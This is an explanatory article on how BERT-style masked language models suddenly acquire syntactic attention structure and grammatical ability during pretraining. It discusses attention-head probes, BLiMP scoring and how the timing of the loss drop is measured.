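# Sudden syntax acquisition in masked language model pretraining

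## What is a masked language model, and how can its attention follow grammar?

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to fill in words hidden at random from a text, using the words on both sides of each gap. The best known is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google described in *BERT* (2018). BERT's training text has no labels for subjects, objects or other grammatical relations. Yet models of this kind nearly always give grammatical wordings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, according to *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies. Some of BERT's internal components also link words in much the same way a linguist would.

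Much of this develops suddenly. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) followed BERT models through pretraining, the long first round of training on raw text. They found a short stretch in which the prediction error falls sharply while the grammatical links form inside the network. Scores on grammar tests jump soon afterwards, but the order of events doesn't establish that the links produce the ability.

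### Learning from gaps

BERT takes in text as tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones, from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. For each training passage, a program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the network has to predict the original tokens at those positions. The program replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a blank marker and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues added these two exceptions because the blank marker never appears when people later use the network on ordinary text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that a network that only made predictions at blanks might fail to make them anywhere else.

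Take the sentence "My bird builds ugly nests", which Chen and colleagues use as their example, and hide the last word. The network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training scores this output by the negative logarithm of the probability that went to the right answer. If "nests" got a probability of 0.25, the cost is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats (a nat is the unit that comes with natural logarithms). A probability of 0.9 would cost 0.11 nats and a probability of 0.01 would cost 4.6. A network that spread its probability evenly over all 30,000 tokens would incur 10.3, which is roughly where an untrained one starts. The loss is the average of these costs:

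$$L_{\text{MLM}} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \log P(x_i \mid x^{\text{mask}})$$

Here $M$ is the set of picked positions, $x_i$ is the original token at position $i$, and $x^{\text{mask}}$ is the masked passage that the network receives. Because the loss averages logarithms, a fall of one nat means that the geometric mean of the right tokens' probabilities has risen by a factor of about 2.7. So a drop that looks modest on a graph can be a large improvement in prediction. Jurafsky and Martin call the method inefficient because the 85% of tokens that aren't picked serve only as context.

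At each training step, the network makes predictions for a batch of passages. An algorithm then calculates how each parameter affected the loss and adjusts it slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Chen and colleagues used batches of 256 passages of 512 tokens each, or about 131,000 tokens and a little under 20,000 predictions per step. Chang and Bergen give 100,000 to a million steps as the usual length of pretraining. Chen and colleagues set their runs to a million steps but analysed only the first 300,000, the period in which all the runs stayed numerically stable.

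A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at some step. To find out what a model could do halfway through training, researchers have to test a checkpoint from that point. If a change happens between two checkpoints, they can date it only to that interval. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. Researchers can compare runs that differ only in their seed to see how much a result depends on those random choices.

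Loss curves mostly fall smoothly. When one drops suddenly, or a test score jumps, the machine learning literature often calls the change a "phase transition", a term with two meanings that are easy to confuse. Chen and colleagues use it loosely for any sudden change in a model's behaviour during a brief window of training, and treat "breakthrough", "break" and "emergence" as synonyms. In physics and mathematics, it has the much narrower meaning of a singularity, a point at which some quantity that describes the system (or one of its derivatives) jumps or diverges, as the density of water jumps when it boils. This happens only in the limit of an infinitely large system. In a finite system the curve is steep but still smooth, so physicists look for a true transition by checking whether the curve keeps getting steeper as the system grows.

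BERT-Base, the smaller of the two original models and the one that matters here, has 110 million parameters. A steep curve from a network of one finite size cannot show whether a singularity lies behind it, so without further argument, only the loose sense applies to the loss drop in Chen and colleagues' runs. They found an abrupt change over the course of training steps, whereas *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) reports one as the amount of training text varies, with grammatical attention appearing in small BERT models at a critical dataset size.

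### Attention heads and their weights

In BERT-Base, each token has a vector, a list of 768 numbers, which twelve layers revise one after another. At the start, the vector for "nests" depends only on the token and its position. By the end, it should also reflect the sentence around it. The attention heads are the components that carry information from one token to another. Each layer has twelve heads, so there are 144 in all.

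A head works in the same way for every token. It multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each a shorter vector. Then it compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ in the passage and turns the results into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

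Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Each token's weights are positive and add up to 1. The head's output $o_i$ is the average of the values $v_j$, weighted by $\alpha_{ij}$, and it feeds into the next version of token $i$'s vector. When researchers write that one word "attends" to another, they mean only that this weight is large. In BERT, a token can draw on tokens both before and after it, whereas in left-to-right models such as the GPT series, which learn to predict the next word, it can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

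A head's attention pattern is a by-product of training, which adjusts the matrices to lower the loss. Many of these patterns have little to do with grammar. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran a trained BERT on a thousand stretches of Wikipedia and found four heads that put more than half of their weight on the previous token, and five that did the same for the next one. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separator, a marker that BERT's input format places after each passage. They also found that the loss would hardly respond to changes in the attention weights on the separator. They suspect that a head attends to the separator when its usual pattern doesn't apply. A large attention weight therefore need not mean a large influence on the prediction, and this is also true of heads that follow grammar.

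### Grammar as links between words

Testing whether an attention head follows grammar requires a description of grammar that, like attention, links pairs of words. A dependency parse is such a description. Every word except one, the root, is linked to a parent, the word it modifies or completes, and each link has a label for the kind of relation. In "My bird builds ugly nests", the verb "builds" is the root. It is the parent of "bird", its subject, and "nests", its direct object. "Bird" is the parent of the possessive "my", and "nests" is the parent of the adjectival modifier "ugly".

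Such links would help with filling gaps. If "nests" is missing, the two words that narrow it down most are its parent in the parse, "builds", whose object must be something that can be built, and its child, "ugly", which modifies a noun. A head that reliably moved information along such links would lower the loss, which is a reason to expect training to produce one.

But three of the four links in this example join a word to the word immediately on its right. A head that always put its weight one place to the right, regardless of grammar, would find the parents of "my", "bird" and "ugly", and miss only that of "nests". Any claim that a head follows grammar therefore needs a comparison with the best fixed-offset rule.

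Clark and colleagues made that comparison. They took each head as it stood, with no further training, and treated the word that got the most weight as the head's answer. Then they checked the answers against the parses of *Wall Street Journal* articles in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated sentences, in both directions (child to parent and parent to child). For each relation they reported the best head alongside the best fixed-distance rule, such as "two words to the left". The figures for the relations in the example, measured over the whole test collection, are these:

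| Word | Parent | Relation | Best head | Best fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My | bird | possessive | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| bird | builds | subject | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| ugly | nests | adjectival modifier | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| nests | builds | direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |

The direct-object result is the most impressive. Objects sit at varying distances from their verbs, so no fixed rule is right more than 40% of the time, but one of the 144 heads is right 87% of the time. Another head links determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for the fixed rule. For other relations, the heads do little or no better than the rule. The best head for nouns that modify other nouns scores 70.4% and the rule scores 70.2%, so this result is no evidence that the head follows grammar.

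No single head handles grammar in general. The best one found 34.5% of all parents, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word to the right. Instead, different heads specialise in different grammatical relations. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to combine the attention weights of all the heads, using word vectors to determine how much weight to give each head for each pair of words. It found 77% of parents, though part of that accuracy comes from the classifier's own training on annotated parses. Chen and colleagues later called the specialisation of heads syntactic attention structure, or SAS. They track it with the unlabeled attachment score, the share of words whose parent can be correctly identified from the attention weights.

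In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) tested how many of the 48 attention heads in a translation model's encoder, which processes the source sentence, were needed for translation. They gave each head a gate that could close and switch the head off, then continued training the finished model with a penalty for every open gate, to remove heads while keeping the translations as good as possible. On one English–Russian dataset, they removed 38 of the 48 heads, and the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by only 0.15 points from about 30.

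The heads that remained longest during pruning had a recognisable function, usually attending to a neighbouring word or to a word in a particular grammatical relation. Chen and colleagues cite this as evidence that pruning specialised heads does more damage than pruning others. That is a fair inference from the pruning order, though Voita and colleagues did not directly compare the damage from removing each kind of head.

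In 2020, Manning, Clark and three co-authors concluded more broadly in *Emergent Linguistic Structure in Artificial Neural Networks Trained by Self-Supervision* that a network can learn a good deal of syntactic structure from word prediction alone, without labelled sentences.

All of these studies examined networks after their main training. The accuracies in the table are observations of attention, which have often proved unreliable as explanations. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which very different attention weights led to identical predictions. Pruning is better evidence because it changes the network, but it tests what a trained network still uses, which can differ from what the network needed in order to learn.

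One of Voita and colleagues' heavily pruned models, with 8 of its 48 encoder heads left and similar cuts elsewhere, scored 29.06 BLEU. When they trained a model with the same configuration of heads from scratch, it reached only 28.56. The gap is small, but it suggests that some of the heads the finished model could do without had been useful during training.

The syntactic heads in BERT could be a case of this too, needed for learning grammar whether or not the finished model uses them. Or they could be a side effect, forming while the network learns grammar elsewhere. A trained BERT with a head that finds direct objects 87% of the time is compatible with both possibilities. To tell them apart, researchers would have to stop the heads from forming and see whether the network still learns grammar.

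## How are syntactic attention and grammatical ability measured?

Such an experiment must measure, at each checkpoint, how closely the attention weights follow the parse and how reliably the model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. Chen and colleagues compute the first measure from the attention weights alone and the second from the predicted probabilities alone, so the calculation itself doesn't make one rise with the other. They then use a formula to identify when each measure jumps. The choices made in these steps affect what a sudden rise means.

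### From attention weights to parents

The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is a standard measure of parser accuracy. It is the share of words for which the parser picks the correct parent, regardless of how it labels the relation. Attention heads don't output a parse, so Chen and colleagues extract one with a probe they adapted from Clark and colleagues.

A parse links words, but attention links tokens, and BERT's tokenizer splits about 8% of the words in Clark and colleagues' data into several tokens. The probe therefore first converts attention between tokens into attention between words. Suppose the tokenizer had split "nests" into "nest" and "s". The probe adds the weights going to a split word, so if "builds" puts 0.25 on "nest" and 0.20 on "s", it puts 0.45 on "nests". It averages the weights coming from a split word, so if "nest" puts 0.70 on "builds" and "s" puts 0.50, then "nests"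 puts 0.60 on "builds". After this conversion, each word's weights still add up to 1.

Here are the merged weights of an invented head, A, for the sentence "My bird builds ugly nests". Each row shows how one word distributes its attention.

| From \ to | My | bird | builds | ugly | nests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| bird | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
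| builds | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| ugly | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| nests | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

For each word $i$, the head's answer is the other word with the strongest link to it in either direction:

$$f_h(i) = \arg\max_{j \neq i}\ \max(\alpha_{ij}, \alpha_{ji})$$

The strongest link for "nests" is to "builds" (0.60), and the strongest link for "my" is to "bird" (0.50). Both are the correct parents. The strongest link for "ugly" is to "builds" (0.45), which is wrong. "Bird" puts its own largest weight, 0.40, on its parent, "builds", but "my" puts 0.50 on "bird", so the probe wrongly picks "my" as the parent of "bird".

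That last error comes from the probe, which takes the larger of the two weights and so discards the direction of the link. Two words can then each be predicted as the other's parent, and at most one of those predictions can be right. Clark and colleagues scored the two directions separately. With their method, this head would find three parents out of four by looking only from child to parent. They found that this direction worked better for every relation they listed except objects of prepositions, probably because a word has only one parent but may have several children.

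A second invented head, B, always puts most of its weight on the next word: 0.60 from "my" to "bird", 0.70 from "bird" to "builds", 0.50 from "builds" to "ugly" and 0.80 from "ugly" to "nests". The results for the two heads are as follows.

| Word | Relation | Right parent | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My | possessive | bird | bird | bird |
| bird | subject | builds | My | builds |
| ugly | adjectival modifier | nests | builds | nests |
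| nests | direct object | builds | builds | ugly |

The root, "builds", doesn't count. For each relation, the probe then selects the head with the highest accuracy on that relation, and pools the results over all words:

$$\text{UAS} = \frac{\sum_R |R| \, \max_h a_h(R)}{\sum_R |R|}$$

Here $|R|$ is the number of word pairs with relation $R$, and $a_h(R)$ is the share of those pairs for which head $h$ gives the right parent. In the example, the UAS uses head A for direct objects, head B for subjects and adjectives, and either head for possessives. The UAS is 100%, even though A gives the right parent for only two of the four words and B's attention doesn't depend on grammar. In the real measurement, Chen and colleagues choose among BERT's 144 heads and score them on 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank.

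### How easy is it to get a high UAS?

Head B does well because many words are adjacent to their parents, so the choice of fixed-offset baseline matters when judging a UAS. Clark and colleagues report 26.3% for always guessing the next word to the right, which is a fair baseline for a single head. It is too low when the head is chosen separately for each relation, because the baseline's offset should then be chosen separately for each relation too.

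Across the nine common relations that Clark and colleagues list, the best fixed-offset rules average about 54% and the best heads about 73%, without weighting for how often each relation occurs. Heads that attend to fixed positions might therefore be enough to reach a UAS of around 50%. The margin varies a great deal between relations. For verb particles (the "up" in "give up"), the best head scores 99.1%, but an offset rule already scores 91.4%. For objects of prepositions, the best head scores 76.3% against 34.6% for an offset rule, and for clauses that serve as the complement of a verb, 48.8% against 12.4%. These last two relations give much better evidence of grammatical attention, although the best head scores under 50% on clausal complements.

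Picking the best head for each relation also inflates the score because the probe takes the relation from the annotated parse to choose which head to use. Given that "nests" is a direct object, for example, it only has to find the verb. A real parser doesn't have this information. The probe also selects and scores heads on the same text, so luck can raise the score. If each of the 144 heads independently had a 30% chance of being right on any word, the best head would score about 58% on average for a relation with 20 examples and about 33% for one with 2,000. Luck therefore matters mostly for rare relations, which carry little weight in the pooled score.

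Scores are much lower when one head has to handle all relations. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019) tested this in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, using the strongest-link method and a method that forces the predicted links to form a tree, which rules out loops such as "my" and "bird" each being the other's parent. Some heads tracked particular relations significantly better than the baselines, but no head parsed whole sentences significantly better than a trivial rule. This is consistent with the 34.5% that Clark and colleagues reported for their best single head.

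The overall UAS in *Attention Head Specialization* is a single-head score, based on one head in one direction, chosen once for all relations. The paper reports accuracy by relation separately. Its overall score differs from Chen and colleagues' UAS, which is easy to miss because the two works use the same name and the paper refers to Chen and colleagues' code when describing its method. The same trained BERT could have a UAS of 34.5% on the single-head definition and about 70% on Chen and colleagues' definition. The models also differ, and the small BERT in *Attention Head Specialization* has only 32 heads to choose from. It makes sense to compare when the two curves turn upward, but not how high they go.

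Left-to-right models need a different adjustment because each pair of words has only one attention link, from the later word to the earlier one. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, use that link whichever word is the parent. This favours links from earlier tokens. In a passage of 1,024 tokens, the tenth token spreads its attention over ten tokens, giving each an average of 0.1, while the weight it gets from a later token averages about 0.002. Aoyama and Wilcox tried rescaling the weights to correct for this and got similar results, so they kept the unscaled version.

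The classifier that Clark and colleagues trained on all the heads helps test whether a probe could find grammar in any set of attention weights, trained or not. It found 77% of parents with BERT's attention, but only 30% with attention from a network whose weights were random except for its word and position vectors. A small network given word vectors and distances but no attention found 58%. Pretraining clearly puts grammatical information into the attention weights, but a good deal of parsing is possible from knowing which words are involved and how far apart they are.

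All of these scores depend on the annotators' conventions. One of BERT's heads marks the *'s* in a possessive as the dependent of the possessed noun, whereas the standard annotation marks the owner's name. Clark and colleagues counted *'s* as correct.

### Sentence pairs that differ in grammar

The second measurement uses only the model's outputs. *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), contains pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped into twelve areas of English grammar. Some pairs are simple, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and the ungrammatical "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". Others test the limits on forming questions, such as "Which bikes is John fixing?" and the ungrammatical "Which is John fixing bikes?" A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical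 sentence the higher score, so guessing yields 50%.

A program generated the sentences from templates written by linguists, using a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. To check them, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people each judge five pairs from every set. The majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of pairs, and individuals agreed 88.6% of the time. The individual figure is the usual human benchmark, so a model scoring in the high eighties is about as accurate as one person answering alone.

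Chance is not the only useful lower benchmark. Warstadt and colleagues also tested a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it using counts of word sequences. It scored 61.2% overall, but the average hides large differences between areas:

| Area of grammar | 5-gram model | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of reflexives ("themselves") | 47.9% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
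| Subject–verb agreement | 60.3% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Which objects a verb can take | 71.9% | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| Irregular verb forms | 79.5% | 84.1% | 97.0% |
| All twelve areas | 61.2% | 81.5% | 88.6% |

GPT-2 is a left-to-right neural model from 2019. It is almost perfect on reflexives, where counting short word sequences is useless, so success there is good evidence that a model has learned more than local word patterns. Counting works fairly well on irregular verb forms, so a rise in the BLiMP average from 50% to 60% could come from a model that has learned common word sequences and very little grammar.

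Another problem with the templates, according to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), is that they often produce sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues concede that the program sometimes produces oddities such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but point out that both sentences of a pair are equally odd, so the comparison is still fair. That seems right about meaning, but the lack of variety is harder to dismiss. A thousand pairs from one template are not independent tests, and a model that learns one pattern may gain hundreds of correct answers at once. Chen and colleagues partly allow for this by calculating the error bars on their BLiMP curves from the variation between sets, not between individual pairs.

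### Scoring a sentence with a model that fills gaps

A left-to-right model gives the probability of a sentence directly, as the product of its predictions for each token. BERT can't do this, because its predictions also draw on the tokens that follow. Chen and colleagues use a substitute, pseudo-log-likelihood, which Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, tested widely. It works by hiding the first token, recording the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer, restoring the token, and moving on to the next. The score is the sum:

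$$\text{PLL}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence with only token $i$ hidden. A sentence of $n$ tokens takes $n$ passes through the network. At eight tokens per sentence, all of BLiMP would take over a million passes for each checkpoint.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the comparison with "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". They suppose that the model gives the first sentence an average log-probability of −0.8 per token and the second −6.0. The model gets the pair right because the first average is higher. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is then about 0.45 for the first sentence and 0.0025 for the second. If each sentence has five tokens, the log-probabilities sum to −4 and −30.

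The mistake in the second sentence can lower the score at several positions. The model can assign a lower probability to "himself" because "patients" is plural, and to "patients" because "himself" is singular. With a left-to-right model, the two sentences' word scores would differ only at the last word, because everything before it is identical.

Pseudo-log-likelihood measures how well the tokens fit each other rather than how probable the sentence is. In an example from Salazar and colleagues, GPT-2 gives "San Francisco" a log-probability of −8.7, nearly all of it from predicting "San" without any context. RoBERTa, a masked model like BERT but trained on more text, gives it a pseudo-log-likelihood of −1.0, because "San" is almost certain once "Francisco" is visible. This mostly helps when testing grammar, since rare words lower the score less. It also gives masked models an advantage. In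 "The pamphlets about Winston Churchill have resembled those photographs", BERT can use the words after the verb and scores "have" higher, while GPT-2, which has just processed a singular name, scores "has" higher. BERT-Base scores 84.2% on BLiMP by this method, compared with 82.6% for a GPT-2 with about three times as many parameters, but that small lead doesn't show that BERT has greater grammatical ability.

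The same property gives far too high a score to words that the tokenizer splits into several pieces, which are usually rare words. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) gives the example of "souvenir", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "so", "uven" and "ir". Each piece is easy to guess from the other two, even in a sentence where nobody would expect a souvenir. Kauf and Ivanova correct this bias by also hiding the later pieces of a word whenever the model has to predict an earlier one. *AmchiBias* (2026), a test for stereotypes about groups in Goa, uses their method.

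The correction makes little difference to the average BLiMP score, because the two sentences in a pair share most of their words. It raises BERT-Base's score from 84.2% to 84.7%. Scores in individual areas change more, for example rising from 79.6% to 81.9% on verbs and adjectives that take an infinitive, and falling from 71.2% to 69.8% on quantifiers. Chen and colleagues used the uncorrected score. An error of this size can't produce a jump of ten points or more. However, Kauf and Ivanova tested only fully trained models, and the bias could be larger in a half-trained model that has learned to complete words but little else.

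Sentence length can also affect the scores. The two sentences in a BLiMP pair can have different numbers of tokens, because BLiMP matches their length in vocabulary items and counts "drop by" as one item, just like "visit". *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, a 2024 study of scoring methods, found that such differences bias methods that use the model's probability for a sentence directly. Chen and colleagues' formula is a sum, but their example uses averages, and the two are guaranteed to agree only if both sentences have the same number of tokens.

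### Dating a jump

With a UAS and a BLiMP score for each checkpoint, Chen and colleagues still need a rule for when each curve turns upward. They look for the point at which the slope increases most:

$$\text{break}(f, \Delta) = \arg\max_t\ [f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)]$$

The first bracket is the change over the next $\Delta$ steps and the second is the change over the previous $\Delta$ steps. Their difference approximates the curve's acceleration, multiplied by $\Delta^2$. If there is no checkpoint at the required distance, Chen and colleagues estimate the value from the checkpoints they have. Here is an invented example with $\Delta$ = 5,000 steps:

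| Step | UAS | Change in slope | Loss | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | | 6.0 | |
| 15,000 | 22% | 0 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| 20,000 | 24% | +26 | 5.8 | −1.7 |
| 25,000 | 52% | −22 | 4.0 | +0.4 |
| 30,000 | 58% | −5 | 2.6 | +1.3 |
| 35,000 | 59% | | 2.5 | |

UAS rises by 2 points in the interval before step 20,000 and by 28 points in the interval after it, a difference of 26. This is the largest value in the column, so the break is at step 20,000, the last checkpoint before the jump. Chen and colleagues call the break in the UAS curve the structure onset and the break in the BLiMP accuracy curve the capabilities onset.

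When applied to the loss, the formula as printed finds the end of the drop instead of the start. Its largest value is +1.3 at step 30,000, where the loss levels off. The drop starts at step 20,000, where the value is most negative, so one has to look for the minimum to find the start.

The formula can date a break but can't show that one occurred, because it returns an answer for any curve, including one that rises gently over 200,000 steps. It is also sensitive to noise. If each measurement has an independent random error of 1 point, the change in slope has an error of about 2.4 points ($\sqrt{1 + 4 + 1}$, since the middle value counts twice). A larger $\Delta$ smooths out small wobbles between checkpoints but makes the date less precise.

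Aoyama and Wilcox avoid the problem of small fluctuations by defining the breakthrough as the first checkpoint at which the score exceeds a fixed threshold. This also suits their early checkpoints, which they saved at doubling intervals, so no single $\Delta$ would fit. But the timing of the breakthrough then depends on the threshold. In the example, the breakthrough comes at step 25,000 with a threshold of 50% and at step 30,000 with a threshold of 55%, while the acceleration formula puts it at step 20,000. A gap of a few thousand steps between two onsets therefore means little unless both were measured with the same rule.

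The attention score and BLiMP accuracy are both all-or-nothing on each item. A head's prediction changes only when one attention weight overtakes another, and a BLiMP pair counts as correct only when the grammatical sentence scores higher than the ungrammatical one. Suppose the grammatical sentence starts 3 nats behind and gains 0.1 nats every thousand steps. Accuracy on that pair stays at zero for 30,000 steps and then jumps to one. If many pairs switch at about the same time, steady learning will look like a sudden jump, so Chen and colleagues also plotted continuous versions of both scores.

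## What happens during the sudden drop in loss?

In each of Chen and colleagues' ordinary training runs, the loss falls steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. Attention heads begin to follow grammar as this drop starts, and BLiMP accuracy starts to rise before the loss levels off. The order is the same in all three runs, though the checkpoints are too far apart to determine the exact timing.

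### The baseline runs

Chen and colleagues trained BERT-Base from three seeds, largely following the recipe that *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) used to reproduce BERT. The exact text used to train the original BERT isn't available, so they used BookCorpus, a collection of about 11,000 books, and a May 2020 copy of English Wikipedia. Every passage was 512 tokens long from the start, whereas Devlin and colleagues used 128-token passages for the first 90% of training.

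An optimiser called AdamW adjusts the parameters after each batch. Its learning rate, which scales the adjustments, rises to 0.0001 over the first 10,000 steps (the warm-up) and then falls linearly. The analysis ends at step 300,000. Beyond that point, Chen and colleagues would often have had to restart an unstable run or change its numerical precision, which could itself cause a sudden change.

They equate 100,000 steps with about 13 million tokens, and 300,000 steps with about 39 million. Both figures are too low by a factor of about a thousand, because at 131,000 tokens per step, 100,000 steps come to 13.1 billion tokens.

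On the corrected figures, the loss drops between about 2.6 billion and 3.9 billion tokens into training. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) assembled a corpus from the same two sources and counted 5.7 billion tokens. If Chen and colleagues' corpus is about that size, the whole drop happens during the first pass through the text.

### The order of events

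At about step 20,000, UAS rises sharply from roughly 10% to roughly 40% and then levels off. This rise is the structure onset. In each of the three runs, nearly all of the rise happens in one short window, though the runs differ in how steady the score is afterwards.

A score of 40% is well below the roughly 70% that Clark and colleagues' results for individual relations suggest. The probe probably accounts for much of the gap, because it ignores the direction of attention. If a head always puts 0.6 of its weight on the next word, every word has an equally strong link to both of its neighbours, and the probe's choice between them is arbitrary. A fixed-offset rule that finds half the parents in Clark and colleagues' test could find far fewer in this one. Heads that do follow grammar also lose points, as in the earlier example where "my" became the parent of "bird".

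It's hard to judge from the score's level alone how grammatical the attention is. Before the jump, the score is so low that probably few heads attend consistently even to neighbouring words. Some of the rise may come from such positional heads rather than grammatical ones, and only a fixed-offset baseline for the same probe could separate the two contributions.

The network also becomes a better starting point for other tasks at about the same time. GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, is a collection of nine English tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint on these tasks, meaning they continued its training with three passes through labelled examples. The average score jumps at the structure onset, as do the scores on most individual tasks. However, accuracy on RTE, a task about whether one text implies another,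 stays between roughly 50% and 57% throughout, little better than guessing.

BLiMP accuracy rises later than UAS, but the GLUE average rises at the same time as UAS, as far as one can tell from the checkpoints. This complicates the idea that structure comes before ability. GLUE involves fine-tuning, which can draw on any useful information in the network's vectors, even if the network doesn't yet use it to fill gaps. BLiMP depends on the probabilities that the network assigns without further training.

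The loss is still falling fast after UAS levels off. In this second part of the drop, BLiMP accuracy starts to rise from not far above chance, which marks the capabilities onset. Accuracy improves clearly in most areas of grammar at this point.

In some areas, however, accuracy falls at the structure onset. Chen and colleagues call this intriguing but don't explain it. They plot scores for seven areas, including quantifiers, ellipsis and the limits on forming questions, and the lowest scores are about 40%, which is worse than guessing. A half-learned rule could produce such scores. For example, a network might go from guessing verb forms to matching each verb to the nearest noun. Given "The pamphlets about Winston Churchill have resembled those photographs", it would then assign a higher probability to "has" than to "have". On a thousand sentence pairs with the same template, its accuracy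 would drop from about 50% towards zero.

These dips also affect when the capabilities onset appears, because Chen and colleagues date it from the average over all of BLiMP. If some areas improve at the structure onset while others get worse, the average can stay level until the declines stop. This can't fully explain the delay, since most areas improve at the capabilities onset, but it could make the two onsets look more clearly separated than they are.

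| Stage | Loss | UAS | BLiMP accuracy | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the structure onset | Falls slowly | Around 10% | Not far above 50% | Falls steeply |
| Structure onset, about step 20,000 | Starts to plunge | Jumps | Dips in some areas | Starts to rise |
| Between the onsets | Keeps plunging | Levels off around 40% | Little change on average | Rises |
| Capabilities onset, before about step 30,000 | Still falling | Roughly level | Jumps | Starts to fall again |
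| Step 100,000 | 1.77 | Roughly level | 74% | Falls slowly |

The last column is a measure of complexity, explained below. Between steps 100,000 and 300,000, the network keeps getting better at predicting masked tokens. Its loss falls further, from 1.77 to 1.55 nats, so the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the right tokens rises from 17% to 21%. Over the same steps, the GLUE average stays at 74% and BLiMP accuracy rises only from 74% to 75%, which is well within the margin of error.

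A BLiMP score of 75% is also about nine points lower than the 84.2% that Salazar and colleagues measured for the original BERT-Base with the same scoring method. The baseline runs therefore show how a rather weak BERT learns grammar, at least over their first 300,000 steps. A better-trained BERT might learn grammar the same way, but showing this would require separate evidence.

Chen and colleagues write that the internal representation of grammar "precipitates" the grammatical behaviour. They compare the sequence to a chess task in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Only large models could find a checkmate in one move, but smaller models had already improved steadily at proposing legal moves. The comparison shows how one ability can depend on another, but it is less helpful for explaining the suddenness, since the legal moves improved gradually and UAS jumps.

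Along with grammar, the baseline network's predictions of hidden tokens improve at the structure onset. Chen and colleagues took short extracts of various lengths from text outside the training set, hid one token in each, and recorded the probability the network gave to the right answer. It improved at every length, apparently at the same time. Because these gains coincide, the timing alone can't establish that BLiMP accuracy depends on the attention heads in particular. Chen and colleagues also note that finished models with a higher UAS don't score higher on BLiMP.

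### A rise in complexity between the onsets

Chen and colleagues also asked whether the network's representations become simpler or more complex as it learns. Their main measure is the two-nearest-neighbour intrinsic dimension (Facco and colleagues, 2017), which estimates how many independent directions a cloud of points spreads out in locally. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, even though locating a point on it in the room takes three coordinates. For BERT, each passage supplies one point, the 768-number vector of the marker that opens the passage.

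The method uses only the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and to its second-nearest, $r_2$. If the points are spread evenly in the neighbourhood, the nearest one is equally likely to lie anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. In $d$ dimensions, a ball whose radius is smaller by a factor of $\mu$ has only $\mu^{-d}$ of the volume. The probability that the ratio $r_2/r_1$ exceeds $\mu$ is therefore $\mu^{-d}$, and solving for $d$ gives:

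$$d = -\frac{\ln(1 - F(\mu))}{\ln \mu}$$

Here $F(\mu)$ is the share of points whose ratio is at most $\mu$. The dimension is about 5 if half of the points have a ratio below 1.15, and about 10 if half have a ratio below 1.07. In a high-dimensional cloud, the second neighbour is hardly further away than the first.

In the baseline runs, intrinsic dimension declines for most of training. It falls steeply just before the structure onset, then abruptly starts to rise and keeps rising until the capabilities onset. After that, it declines again.

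A second measure, an approximation of Fisher information, has a similar peak. Fisher information measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to small changes in its parameters. Chen and colleagues approximate it by the squared length of the loss gradient, $\|\nabla L_{\text{MLM}}\|^2$, where the gradient lists the loss's rate of change with respect to each parameter. This quantity rises sharply while the syntactic heads form, abruptly stops rising at the capabilities onset, and then slowly declines.

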